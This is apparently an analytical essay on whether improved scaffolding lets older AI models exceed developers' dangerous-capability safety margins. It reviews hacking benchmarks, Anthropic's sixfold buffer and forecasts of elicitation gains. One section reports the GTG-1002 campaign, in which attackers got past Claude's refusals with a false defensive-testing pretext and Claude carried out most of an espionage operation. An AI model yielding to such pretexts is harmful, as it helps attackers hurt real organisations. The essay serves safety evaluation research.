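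OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) had reported much lower scores on the company's own exercises, with the model solving 19% of high-school-level challenges with ten attempts and at most 1% of harder ones. These exercises were probably harder for GPT-4o than Palisade's, because OpenAI allowed up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt, while Palisade's baseline allowed only ten actions and still solved half of its exercises. The rise from 19% to 95% therefore does not measure the benefit of a better scaffold, and we can't tell from these figures what Palisade's agent would have scored on OpenAI's exercises.

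### GPT-5 in XBOW's platform

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported in the system card that the model's main reasoning version was about as good at hacking challenges as o3, an earlier model. Without hints, that version completed none of five simulated network attacks in 30 tries at each. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 was below its High threshold for hacking, but warned that better scaffolding could substantially raise the scores.

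About a week later, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) claimed to have done this in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*. XBOW sells automated penetration testing, in which software attacks a customer's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. Its agent's pass rate on the company's internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%.

Both scores come from inside XBOW's platform. The agent scored 55% with a combination of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models, and 79% after XBOW replaced them with GPT-5. The 24-point gain therefore measures the benefit of changing the model. To show what the platform added, XBOW would also have had to run GPT-5 on the same benchmark in a plain scaffold. In XBOW's test on real websites, the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets with GPT-5 as with the older models in the same time, but this comparison has the same limitation.

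The results suggest that OpenAI's tests missed something. OpenAI found little difference between GPT-5 and o3, but de Moor and Ziegler wrote that GPT-5 had helped them a great deal and o3 only a little. An improvement that hardly shows in a simple scaffold may matter much more in a better one. For example, a model may be able to write long, correct sequences of commands only when it has suitable tools to run them.

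OpenAI's system card contains some support for this. Pattern Labs, an outside security company, tested GPT-5 before release and tried to draw out its full abilities. It found that GPT-5 did better than o3 and solved several challenges that o3 had failed. GPT-5 still solved none of the four hardest challenges, and Pattern Labs expected it to be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. In OpenAI's own network tests, a smaller version of GPT-5 did better than the main one. OpenAI thought this was probably because the main version tended to produce shorter solutions, so it might have scored higher if a tester had got it to keep working.

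XBOW had demonstrated its platform with other models the week before GPT-5 came out. OpenAI couldn't have downloaded the platform, but it could have built a similar system with specialised tools, agents for different kinds of flaw and a coordinator to direct them.

There is little independent evidence. *GPT-5 is not a good web application tester in 2025*, a personal blog post (strayvoltage, 2025), concluded from the writer's own experiments that people still tested web applications better and that many claims for AI penetration testing were inflated. One tester's experience is weak evidence and can't settle whether XBOW's private tools make the difference. But XBOW has an obvious interest in saying they do, and its published figures don't establish it.

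### Puzzles scored by a third party

ARC Prize's earlier benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, allows a better comparison because the foundation scores entries itself, on tasks the entries' builders haven't seen. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The system has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. It gets two guesses.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. At its highest reasoning setting, the model alone scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2 for $1.90 per task. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that scored 72.9% for $38.99 per task. Johan Land, an independent researcher, submitted the system on 15 December, and ARC Prize announced the result on 3 February 2026.

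Land's system produces up to 29 answers to each puzzle. Some come from a text description of the grids, some from a picture, and some from a program that the model writes to carry out the puzzle's rule. GPT-5.2 produces 21 of the answers, Google's Gemini 3 produces seven, and Claude Opus 4.5 produces one. Three more copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the answers and the reasoning behind them, and choose which two to submit.

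The gain over GPT-5.2 alone was 20 points, at about 20 times the cost. GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's more expensive version, scored only 1.3 points more than the standard model, at about eight times the cost per task. Land thinks the variety of answers matters, because on the hardest puzzles most attempts make the same mistake. The method of choosing between answers mattered less. On the public tasks, a simple majority vote over the same answers would have solved seven fewer of the 167 test grids, or about 4 points.

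The official test may have understated the system's ability. OpenAI's privacy settings for the run prevented the models from testing and correcting their programs, and many requests to OpenAI's servers failed. Land measured 76.1% on the public tasks, but he had tuned the system on those, so the official figure is more reliable.

A system by the company Poetiq allows a simpler comparison because it used only one model. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that the system raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%. ARC Prize verified the 54% score, which cost about $30 per task. Land's abstract mistakenly gives 54% as the score of Gemini 3 Pro on its own.

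Poetiq's system has the model check and improve its answers, a method that was already common. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of refinement loop the defining theme of 2025. Land found that repeated refinement made his own system worse because the answers became too similar. He developed his approach on older models during the autumn, so it also predated GPT-5.2, although he hadn't yet published it.

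It is unclear how much of either gain would carry over to other work. After Poetiq claimed 75% with GPT-5.2, an observer objected that the method was specific to these puzzles, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Land's system also scored 94.5% on the previous version of the benchmark, which he hadn't used during development, but that version has the same kind of puzzles.

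### Could cheaper models have found what Mythos found?

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and publicised some of the flaws the model had found in important software. These included flaws in two operating systems, a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. Within days, the security company AISLE claimed that much smaller models could recover much of the same analysis.

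Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes a test in which AISLE gave eight cheaper models the FreeBSD function that contained the flaw, along with some context about where its data came from. All eight identified the problem, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one of the eight recovered the full explanation, and another classified the code as safe.

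The models didn't have to search for the flaw, because AISLE had already chosen the function for them. Fort acknowledged that the test did not cover the whole process of finding and exploiting a flaw. He argued that a well-designed scaffold would narrow the search in the same way, so the system around the model, which is the kind of product AISLE sells, mattered more than the model itself.

A perfect score on flawed code also means little without a test on sound code, because a model that calls everything vulnerable would get the same score. After a reader raised this problem, AISLE gave six of the models both the original FreeBSD function and the repaired version, three times each. All six found the flaw in the original every time, but three also reported a flaw in the repaired code every time, and only one cleared it in all three runs. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a forum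 post that reviews the dispute, notes that people often cited AISLE's test as showing far more than AISLE had claimed.

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning software, had five models search the entire file that contained each flaw, running each model eight times per file. None of the 40 runs on the OpenBSD file fully identified the flaw, and only one named the right function as its main finding. On the FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 came closest, naming the right function and part of the problem in two of its eight runs. When given only the FreeBSD function, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 identified the problem in every run.

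In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the same two models did much better with an open-source programming agent. Vidoc had the model divide each file into sections, then had a separate agent examine each section. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, though it had missed it in all eight of Semgrep's runs on the whole file. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw every time. They also found a flaw in Botan, a security library, but got only partial results on two other programs. Searching a file cost less than $30.

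The two studies suggest that splitting up a file, which takes no new invention, can greatly improve what the same model finds. The evidence isn't strong. Vidoc ran each test only three times, and the studies graded answers differently. Vidoc accepted an "equivalent root cause", while Semgrep looked for particular elements of the explanation. GPT-5.4 also failed to find the OpenBSD flaw in any of Vidoc's runs, although it named the right problem area every time Semgrep showed it the function alone. Vidoc told its agents which file to search and didn't report how many false alarms they raised. It sells software for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, so all three studies come from companies with products to promote.

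These results are consistent with what Anthropic had published about Opus 4.6. It had reported that the model was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, with a success rate near 0% when it had to build a working attack by itself. In one experiment on the Firefox browser, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Vidoc didn't try to reproduce the attack that Mythos Preview had built, and AISLE only asked its models how they would build one. The models gave plausible ideas, but AISLE didn't run any of them.

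Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* has since reported that AISLE found more than 200 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in real software, using widely available models or models derived from open ones. In one April release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, AISLE received credit for five vulnerabilities and Anthropic for one. Outsiders can check such credits, which makes them better evidence than an internal benchmark. But the credits reflect each company's staff, tools and spending as well as its model, so they don't show how much a scaffold adds.

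Weak models may not benefit at all. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a workflow for finding vulnerabilities, built by the engineer who added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998. He got it working with GLM 5.1, an open model hosted by its developer, but not with a smaller version of Qwen 3.5. Glazunov and Brand likewise found in 2024 that smaller models couldn't handle Naptime's tools.

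### The GTG-1002 attacks

The cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic named GTG-1002 had real victims, unlike the tests described so far, which had a score or a known answer. The attackers built the agent software themselves. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, disclosed it in November, and attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state.

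*Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that attackers used Claude to try to get into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. The attackers got past its refusals by claiming to be a security company doing defensive testing.

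That percentage is Claude's share of the work, not how often the work succeeded. Even if Claude did 90% of the steps, the campaign could have failed without a person to make a few crucial decisions. The percentage also can't be compared with a pre-release score, because no test had measured how much of a real espionage campaign Claude could carry out. Anthropic's evaluations had shown hacking ability doubling in six months, but the company wrote that it was struck by how quickly attackers had used such abilities at scale.

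The false story got around a safeguard but didn't make Claude more capable. The agent software may have made it more capable, but agents that let a model run security tools were already well known, as Naptime and Palisade's work had shown the year before. Anthropic is also the only source for this account, since only the company could see what the attackers had asked its model to do.

### Which version counts in biology?

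Outside tests of GPT-5's biological knowledge show how a later tester could report a gain where none had occurred. Before release, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested both the public model and a helpful-only version that did not refuse requests. OpenAI's system card reports that the public model refused every prompt in the longer tests, which involved planning or carrying out a piece of work. The helpful-only version beat experienced people on most of these tests, though it did slightly worse than people at automating a laboratory procedure.

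The helpful-only scores are the better baseline for those tests, but not for every test. On a set of questions about human pathogens, the helpful-only version scored 42.9% and the public model scored 53.7%. An outsider who ran the public model a year later and compared its score with the helpful-only score would find an apparent gain of almost 11 points, even though the model had not improved.

SecureBio found GPT-5 about as capable as o3 overall, and noted that results on one long task depended heavily on how testers configured the model. SecureBio's scores for both versions could be a baseline for measuring later gains in biology, if later testers used the same version and settings.

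### Unused, underfunded or invented later?

| Case | Model and release | Earlier result | Outsiders' result | What they changed | Did the technique exist at release? | Are the tests comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Naptime | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 0.05 in Meta's test, April 2024 | 0.71 with one attempt, 1.00 with ten, June 2024 | Room to reason, tools and repeated attempts | Yes | Mostly |
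| Palisade Research | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 19% on OpenAI's high-school exercises | 95% on InterCode-CTF, December 2024 | Written reasoning, planning and better tools | Yes, except for planning by o1-preview | Not with OpenAI's figure, but Palisade's own baseline was 50% with ten attempts |
| XBOW | GPT-5, August 2025 | No simulated network attack completed without hints | 79% on XBOW's benchmark, against 55% with older models, August 2025 | Specialised tools and several agents | Yes, but it was private | No |
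| Land | GPT-5.2, December 2025, with two slightly older models | 52.9% for GPT-5.2 alone | 72.9%, announced February 2026 | Up to 29 varied answers and a panel of judges | Yes, but unpublished | Same benchmark, at 20 times the cost |
| AISLE | Eight cheaper models, various dates | None for these flaws | Eight of eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, April 2026 | Showed the models the relevant code | Yes | No |
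| GTG-1002 | Claude, in a campaign detected in September 2025 | None for a real campaign | 80 to 90% of the work against about 30 targets, disclosed November 2025 | Agent software and a false story | Probably | No |

The gains from Naptime, Palisade and XBOW came mainly from known techniques that had gone unused. Naptime's step-by-step reasoning and access to tools were already familiar when Meta tested GPT-4 Turbo without them, and Palisade improved GPT-4o with methods from published papers. XBOW's case is less certain, because its figures don't isolate what the platform added.

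Land got his result mostly by spending more money, about 20 times as much per puzzle as GPT-5.2 cost on its own. Producing many answers and choosing among them was an established technique, but some of the gain came from how he varied the answers, so a developer with the same budget wouldn't necessarily have matched it.

AISLE and GTG-1002 don't fit any of the groups because there is no earlier score for the same model on the same task, so there is no measured gain to explain. Vidoc's result with Opus 4.6 would count as an unused technique, but the lower score came from Semgrep, not the model's developer.

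None of the six cases depended mainly on a technique invented after the model's release. Palisade made the clearest use of something newer, o1-preview, which OpenAI released four months after GPT-4o. With o1-preview's plans, Palisade solved two more of the 85 exercises.

The count would probably be higher if outsiders went back to older models more often. Land submitted his system in the same month that GPT-5.2 came out, and XBOW published about a week after GPT-5's release. The Naptime and Palisade results came only about seven months after the models they tested, which left little time for anyone to invent better techniques. StarHarness comes closer to testing the effect of later inventions, but it appeared only five months after GPT-5.4. Measuring what two or three years of new techniques add would require running today's best scaffolds on a model from 2023 or 2024, on the tasks its developer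 originally used.

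## Did the margins absorb the later gains?

Even if somebody reran an old model with today's best scaffold, the new score alone wouldn't show whether the developer had left enough room. To judge that, they would need to know four things about the model:

- how far below the threshold it really was on release day
- how large a margin the developer had left, in the same units
- how much a later technique added in the same dangerous subject
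- whether the model then reached the threshold

Take the invented hacking test again, where 50% is the dangerous level and the developer keeps a 20-point margin, so it brings in stronger safeguards at 30%. For a model that could really do 15% on release day, the possible verdicts are these:

| Verdict | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbed | The gain fitted within the margin, and the model stayed below the threshold | It rises 12 points, to 27% |
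| Margin exceeded but threshold not reached | The gain was larger than the margin, but the model had started far enough down | It rises 25 points, to 40% |
| Threshold reached | The model became dangerous without new training | It rises 35 points, to 50% |
| Cannot be determined | At least one of the four facts is missing | It rises on a different test, or nobody stated the margin |

A model can also reach the threshold after a gain smaller than the margin. If testers reported 28% for a model that could already score 45%, as in the earlier example, a new technique that added only 10 points would raise it to 55%.

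### The verdict on each case

The table below covers the six outside demonstrations, along with Vidoc's work on Opus 4.6, the StarHarness scaffold and Anthropic's own tests before October 2024. Every verdict is "cannot be determined", but the reasons differ.

| Case | Margin in force | Gain measured on the same model? | Why the verdict cannot be determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo | None at release, since OpenAI published its first framework a month later | Yes, from 0.05 to as much as 1.00 | There was no margin to test, and OpenAI hadn't tied a danger level to Meta's benchmark |
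| Palisade Research, GPT-4o | No stated buffer | Yes, about 42 points | OpenAI hadn't tied a danger level to these high-school exercises |
| XBOW, GPT-5 | No figure | No | XBOW compared different models on a private benchmark |
| Land, GPT-5.2 | No figure | Partly, 20 points with help from two other models | The coloured-grid puzzles don't correspond to a dangerous capability |
| AISLE, eight cheaper models | Varied by developer | No | The models had no earlier score, and AISLE had picked out the flawed code for them |
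| GTG-1002, Claude | Headroom of no stated size | No | There was no earlier score, and Anthropic had no threshold for hacking |
| Vidoc, Claude Opus 4.6 | Headroom of no stated size | Roughly, from none of eight runs to three of three on one flaw | Anthropic had no threshold for hacking, and the two studies graded answers differently |
| StarHarness, GPT-5.4 | No figure | Yes, 35 points | The benchmark covers ordinary computer operations |
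| Anthropic's tests before October 2024 | Factor of six, though the tests in one domain weren't explicitly designed for it | No | Anthropic didn't publish scores with the missing techniques added |

Only one case has a numerical margin, and no later gain was measured in it. Palisade's case comes closest to a verdict because the team had a baseline and a later score for one model in a dangerous subject. If OpenAI had set the danger level at 90% on the high-school exercises Palisade used, with a 30-point margin, GPT-4o's rise from about 51% to 93% would have reached the threshold despite the margin. But OpenAI might more plausibly have said that high-school exercises are too easy to signal danger at any score.

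Better tests of Claude's hacking ability wouldn't have shown whether the safety margin was large enough, because Anthropic set no threshold for that ability in version 2.2 or 3.0 of its policy. In version 2.2, it listed destructive cyber attacks as something to investigate and promised to test for them before or after release. Judging whether the GTG-1002 attacks exceeded the margin would require using another company's threshold, such as OpenAI's High level.

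One of Anthropic's other lines does use units that outsiders can measure. Version 2.2 included an early checkpoint for automated research, which a model would reach when it could complete a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. AISI found that with a larger token budget, the best models went from completing hacking tasks of about 2 hours to completing tasks of about 14 hours. An equal gain in software engineering could take a model from the bottom of Anthropic's range to well past the top without any change to its weights. But AISI tested hacking, so its result doesn't show that this has happened in software engineering.

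### How much of a sixfold buffer would the gains use?

Anthropic's original buffer and the gains in the survey by Davidson and colleagues are both factors of training computation, so they can at least go on the same scale. The scale has to be logarithmic, because gains of this kind multiply. If a model at 100 units becomes dangerous at 600, a technique with a gain of 3 takes it to 300. That looks like less than half the distance, but a second gain of 3 would take it to 900. The share of the buffer that a gain g uses is therefore log(g)/log(6):

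| Compute-equivalent gain | Share of a sixfold buffer | Where a model at 100 units ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10% | 120 |
| 2 | 39% | 200 |
| 3 | 61% | 300 |
| 5 | 90% | 500 |
| 9, from two independent gains of 3 | 123% | 900 |
| 20 | 167% | 2,000 |

The survey's favourable cases, with gains of 5 to 20, would use 90% to 167% of the buffer, while its lower estimates for step-by-step prompting, 1.2 to 2, would use 10% to 39%. Two techniques with gains of 3 each could together exceed the buffer.

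These gains don't show that Anthropic's buffer ever failed. They were measured on tests of mathematics, factual knowledge and programming, and may not carry over to dangerous tasks. The researchers who invented the techniques also chose the benchmarks, and Davidson and colleagues warned that those researchers may have been tempted to choose ones that made their methods look good.

Separate gains may not multiply either, and the survey's figures for Minerva, a Google model with extra training on scientific papers, show how much the overlap between techniques can vary. On school mathematics problems, the extra training gave a gain of about 5, and adding majority voting raised it only to 6. On science questions, the extra training also gave about 5, but voting raised it to 12. Together, the two techniques would have used 100% of a sixfold buffer on the mathematics test and 139% on the science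 test. Both figures are rough, since they come from the method that gave the implausible gain of 1.2 million on a harder benchmark. The extra training also wasn't cheap, at about 10% of the cost of the original training.

Some of the techniques, such as step-by-step prompting, were also well known when Anthropic wrote its policy, so a careful tester's score at release would already have included their benefit.

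A factor of six was also the smallest distance from the threshold that Anthropic intended to leave for a released model, and many models may have been much further away. A model at 20 units would need a 30-fold gain to become dangerous. A technique with a 20-fold gain would take it to 400, which exceeds the margin but doesn't reach the threshold. Anthropic hasn't published the actual distance from the threshold for any Claude model in these units, so we can't tell whether this describes a real one.

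### What Anthropic and METR have checked

Anthropic and METR have each partly compared the later gains with the margins. When Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some tests had lacked basic techniques, it said the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team was more precise in the forum discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, saying that there had been "significant under-elicitation" but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across.

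The two statements have different implications for the margin. If the tests had missed very little, the size of the margin would hardly have mattered. According to the employee, the tests had missed a lot, but the risk stayed low because the models were far from the threshold, at a time when Anthropic couldn't confidently measure its margin. If the employee was right, these models probably didn't reach a threshold. But the comment gave no figures for the distance or the missed capability, so we can't tell from it whether the margin would have been large enough to cover what the tests missed.

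METR's review of the Opus 4.6 assessment supports Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR couldn't test the safety margin because Anthropic hadn't stated how large it was.

Anthropic's newer Risk Reports could allow such comparisons. Each report must present evidence about every public model, so readers could compare two reports if Anthropic repeated the same tests on the same model with better scaffolds. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to look back at changes in its safeguards and at some decisions to use models internally, but it didn't promise to check whether later techniques had shown an earlier capability estimate to be too low.

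To do this themselves, outsiders would need a better scaffold, the developer's original tests and settings, and a version of the model without refusals. In the 2024 forum discussion, an Anthropic employee said they knew of no third party that could currently audit how the company applied its policy. Someone from METR replied that METR did have limited capacity for such audits, but that developers' willingness to share access and information was a bigger obstacle.

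### Was an unmeasured margin worth anything?

Critics can argue that a margin nobody could measure gave the public no assurance, because a promise to stay a factor of six below danger is useful only if somebody can tell when the developer has broken it. Anthropic removed the figure on the same day it admitted that it couldn't make confident predictions about the buffer, which critics can read as a concession that the figure had never meant much.

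The original autonomy tests support this criticism, because it was hard to tell where the buffer began and ended. Anthropic defined the dangerous level as 50% success on a set of tasks and also set the early warning at half of five sample tasks, although the warning was meant to come a factor of six earlier. In its report on the Claude 3 models, Anthropic called the warning score a "yellow line" and the threshold a "red line". *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum post, only guesses that the yellow line may be the one with the sixfold buffer.

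The Anthropic employee later explained that the yellow line was the score at which the company could no longer rule out the dangerous capability. Another participant then made sense of the policy by reading the threshold as applying to a broad range of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, and the yellow line as applying to five tasks from that range. One critic accepted this reading and withdrew a claim that Anthropic had misdescribed its threshold.

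Even on this reading, the warning would come early only if the five tasks were easier than the rest, or if the pass mark of one success in ten tries were lenient enough.

SaferAI, a group that assesses how AI companies manage risk, also criticised the replacement. It said that version 2.0 had replaced figures with descriptions and in effect asked people to trust the company, which could change its criteria as models improved. Someone replying in the same discussion agreed that the new policy was vaguer but pointed out that the old thresholds hadn't been precise either. That is a fair defence of version 2.0, but it also suggests that the original buffer was weaker than it had seemed.

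I think the critics are right about verification but go too far if they conclude that the buffer did nothing.

Because of it, Anthropic used the lenient pass mark, which triggers the alarm earlier than a stricter one would. Removing the number also showed only that Anthropic couldn't verify the model's distance from danger, and that distance can be large even if nobody can say exactly how large.

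Anthropic changed the threshold at the same time as the buffer. In the changelog to version 3.0, Anthropic explains that it had come to believe the original level of autonomy wouldn't require ASL-3 safeguards, so in October 2024 it made that level a checkpoint for further testing. If Anthropic was right, its earlier models had been further from real danger than the first policy assumed. But a developer that can raise a threshold afterwards can always report that its margin held. A fair assessment should therefore use the threshold in force at the model's release and consider any later change separately.

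### Newer models may get there first

Defenders of the developers can point out that no public case shows an older model crossing a threshold through better elicitation alone. They can reasonably argue that this is because newer models overtake older ones before better scaffolds can make the older ones dangerous.

By Anthropic's rough estimates in version 2.2, for example, new models would cover a factor of six in about six months, while an old model with fixed weights would need about 20 months. By the time better techniques brought the old model to the threshold, its developer would have had a model that strong for more than a year. The developer would have tested the newer model separately and, if necessary, built safeguards for it. Most attackers would also prefer the newer model, since a good scaffold would often improve it too.

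If this is right, a margin only has to last until a stronger model is just as easy to get, even if people keep using the older one. Anthropic's and OpenAI's precautionary designations fit this pattern, because they applied to new releases such as Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex rather than to old models with new scaffolds.

The argument is much weaker when the developer restricts the newer model. When Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, for example, the public could still use Opus 4.6. An attacker who couldn't get Mythos Preview might well turn to Opus 4.6, so improvements to the older model would matter more. Vidoc found the OpenBSD flaw with Opus 4.6, which suggests that such improvements are possible, although Vidoc had told the agent which file to search.

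Stronger safeguards on the newer model can have the same effect. Suppose danger starts at 600 units, and a new model at 700 has filters that block help with weapons. An older model at 100 has no such filters because it was well below the threshold when it came out. If several new techniques together have a gain of 7, the older model also reaches 700, and attackers can use it without getting past the filters. The developer could prevent this by adding the filters to the older model or withdrawing it, but it can do neither for published weights that people have already downloaded.

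The lack of a public case is also fairly weak evidence, because outsiders seldom retest older models on dangerous tasks. Suppose three older models had crossed a threshold, and there was a 10% chance for each that somebody would discover and publish this. There would still be about a 73% chance (0.9^3) of seeing no public case. The chance of publication might be even lower for biological weapons, since testers may decide the details are too dangerous to share.

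The arrival of a newer model doesn't make the older assessment sound, either. The developer that reported 28% for a model capable of 45% was wrong by 17 points, even if a successor replaced the model before anyone took advantage of the mistake. The developer might well test the successor with the same weak scaffold. If it reported 29%, just under its alarm at 30%, and was again wrong by 17 points, the successor would be capable of 46%. A new technique worth only four points would then take it to the 50% threshold.

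## Can future gains be forecast, or must released models be retested?

A developer can estimate later gains before releasing a model and leave enough room for them below the threshold, or it can retest the model when better techniques appear. Forecasts so far have been too rough to set a precise margin, so a developer that keeps a model on its own servers should also retest it. A developer that publishes the weights depends much more on the forecast, because it can't take the model back.

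### A tenfold gain every year?

Anthropic surveyed its staff when it needed a forecast for Opus 4.6. Two years earlier, Lifland, Becker and Campos had tried to calculate future gains in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (2024), part of SaferAI's work on risk assessment. They started with techniques from the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, added several more, and estimated how fast the combined compute-equivalent gain had grown since 2020.

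They first used each technique's published results to guess its gain on an "average task". Toolformer, for example, had a gain of over 20 on some tests but about 1 on translation, and they gave it 7. They then allowed for overlap with older techniques. Earlier tools for browsing and looking up text already had a combined gain of about 9, so they raised Toolformer's 7 to the power 0.3, which is about 1.8. This made the total gain for tools about 16, rather than the 63 they would have got by multiplying 9 by 7.

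They combined the gains from the five types of technique in a similar way. They counted the largest gain in full, raised the second largest to the power 0.6, the third to 0.36, and so on, then multiplied the results. Gains of 100, 10 and 10 from three types would give a total of about 900 instead of 10,000.

Adding the techniques in order of date gave a total that grew about tenfold a year. But the 0.6 was a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table gives the growth rate for each value that Lifland and colleagues considered defensible, and how long Anthropic's original sixfold buffer would last for a released model at that rate:

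| Overlap constant | Growth in total gain per year | Time to use up a sixfold buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 4 times | 16 months |
| 0.45 | About 6 times | 12 months |
| 0.6 | 10 times | 9 months |
| 0.8 | About 40 times | 6 months |

The buffer would last about 20 months at Anthropic's own informal estimate of a factor of 3 a year. A developer could still plan for the fast end of such a wide range, but it would then have to retest about twice a year or leave a much larger margin.

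Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously. They mainly lacked evidence on how techniques combine. For instance, they had assumed that the search agent LATS mostly replaced the simpler ReAct loop. But on one benchmark, the estimated gains were about 400 for LATS, 4 for ReAct and 1,800 for the two together, slightly more than the product of the separate gains.

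The published results also came from different models, and newer techniques often used more computation per answer, which accounted for some of the apparent progress. But the list probably left out many useful techniques. Lifland and colleagues expected these errors to roughly cancel but had no data to check this.

They also expected gains on a fixed model to slow down eventually. They thought it would be practically impossible to get GPT-2, a model from 2019, to match GPT-4 at competitive programming by improving the software around it. A forecast that extends past gains in a straight line would not account for that limit.

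As a remedy, they proposed testing combinations of techniques on the same model and benchmarks. Five techniques give 32 combinations, including using none. They recommended measuring scores on dangerous tasks directly, without converting them into training computation. That would give developers a forecast in the same units as their thresholds.

### Forecasts with weak and strong scaffolds

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast benchmark scores for the best models available at each date, not for one model with fixed weights. They fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from that rating to the benchmark score. In a test on past results for 38 models, the method's typical error for leading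 models was about 9.5 percentage points.

They made two forecasts where they had the data. The low-elicitation forecast used their own plain scaffold, which had three tools and a limit of 50 messages per task. The high-elicitation forecast added the best publicly reported results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the plain scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

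The forecasts for January 2026 were 54% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 87% with high. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. The high forecast was about 6 points too high, which is within the method's usual error. Human forecasters also overestimated the score, with a median answer of 88% in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* describes progress on the benchmark as surprisingly slow.

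The low forecast is harder to check because few people kept using the same plain scaffold. *AI in 2025* reports 74% for both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which is 20 points above the forecast, but a better scaffold could explain some of the difference.

On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the forecast was much too low. Pimpale and colleagues predicted a score of 0.73 for January 2026 and expected models to reach 1, the expert baseline, around December 2026. The best score was already 1.13 at the end of 2025. That timing was still within their 95% interval for reaching the baseline, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, and a range of almost eight years is too wide for a developer to plan a test schedule around.

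They had predicted 55% to 66% on Cybench, a set of professional hacking exercises. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that Cybench scores rose faster in 2025 than the survey's combined forecast. That was a different forecast, but the miss suggests that progress in hacking was easy to underestimate.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might progress faster than the study's data implied. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* later found that, on three of the four measures it examined, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The benchmark forecasts therefore missed in both directions while developers were changing how they trained models.

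For safety margins, the gap between the two forecasts is more useful than either forecast alone. The method predicted a 90% score on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 with high elicitation and around January 2028 with low elicitation, so a tester with a plain scaffold could be almost two years behind the best users. On Cybench, the gap was only six months, but Pimpale and colleagues thought this was probably because people had put much less effort into getting good scores there. The small gap may therefore be a poor guide to how much more an attacker could get out of a model.

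A rough forecast can still be enough when a model is far from dangerous. In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report*, METR extended the trend in time horizons six months ahead, using deliberately aggressive assumptions, and judged that further development would pose low risk for the threats it considered. METR added that it couldn't rule out a break in the trend, such as an algorithmic breakthrough. Such a forecast can support a decision for six months, after which someone has to reassess the risk.

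### Giving the attacker a budget

Testers can also avoid some of the guesswork by acting as the attacker. They fix a budget, use it to improve the model's performance, and measure the result. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) did this with an open Qwen model in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. Their budget was eight hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, at a rental cost of less than $36.

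They used 90 high-school hacking exercises from InterCode-CTF, the benchmark in Palisade's study, and split them into 54 for practice and 36 for the final test. The imagined attacker could spend the budget on five kinds of improvement:

- making more attempts at each exercise
- allowing more steps in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its instructions after a failure
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful practice attempts
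- having the model redesign the scaffold, using its practice scores as a guide

The model succeeded 58% of the time with one attempt. Rewriting the instructions worked best, raising the success rate within the budget to above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. It needed only one extra step after each failure, and it beat just trying again because the model could learn from what had gone wrong.

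Fine-tuning on just 33 successful attempts also improved results on exercises the model hadn't practised. But longer fine-tuning made the model's answers less varied, so repeated attempts helped less. Redesigning the scaffold produced better versions too, but progress was uneven and required a lot of computation.

The largest gains depended on being able to retry. An attacker can usually do this when studying a copy of a program on their own machine, but a real login page may lock the account after a few failures. An attacker facing such a limit has to improve the agent beforehand and may get only one attempt. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend separate tests for the two situations.

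The result shows how a developer could include some later gains in a model's starting score. Suppose a model scores 28% in an ordinary test, the threshold is 50%, and an attacker with a small budget can raise the score by a relative 40%, to about 39%. The developer should compare 39% with the threshold, which leaves a margin of 11 percentage points for later inventions instead of 22.

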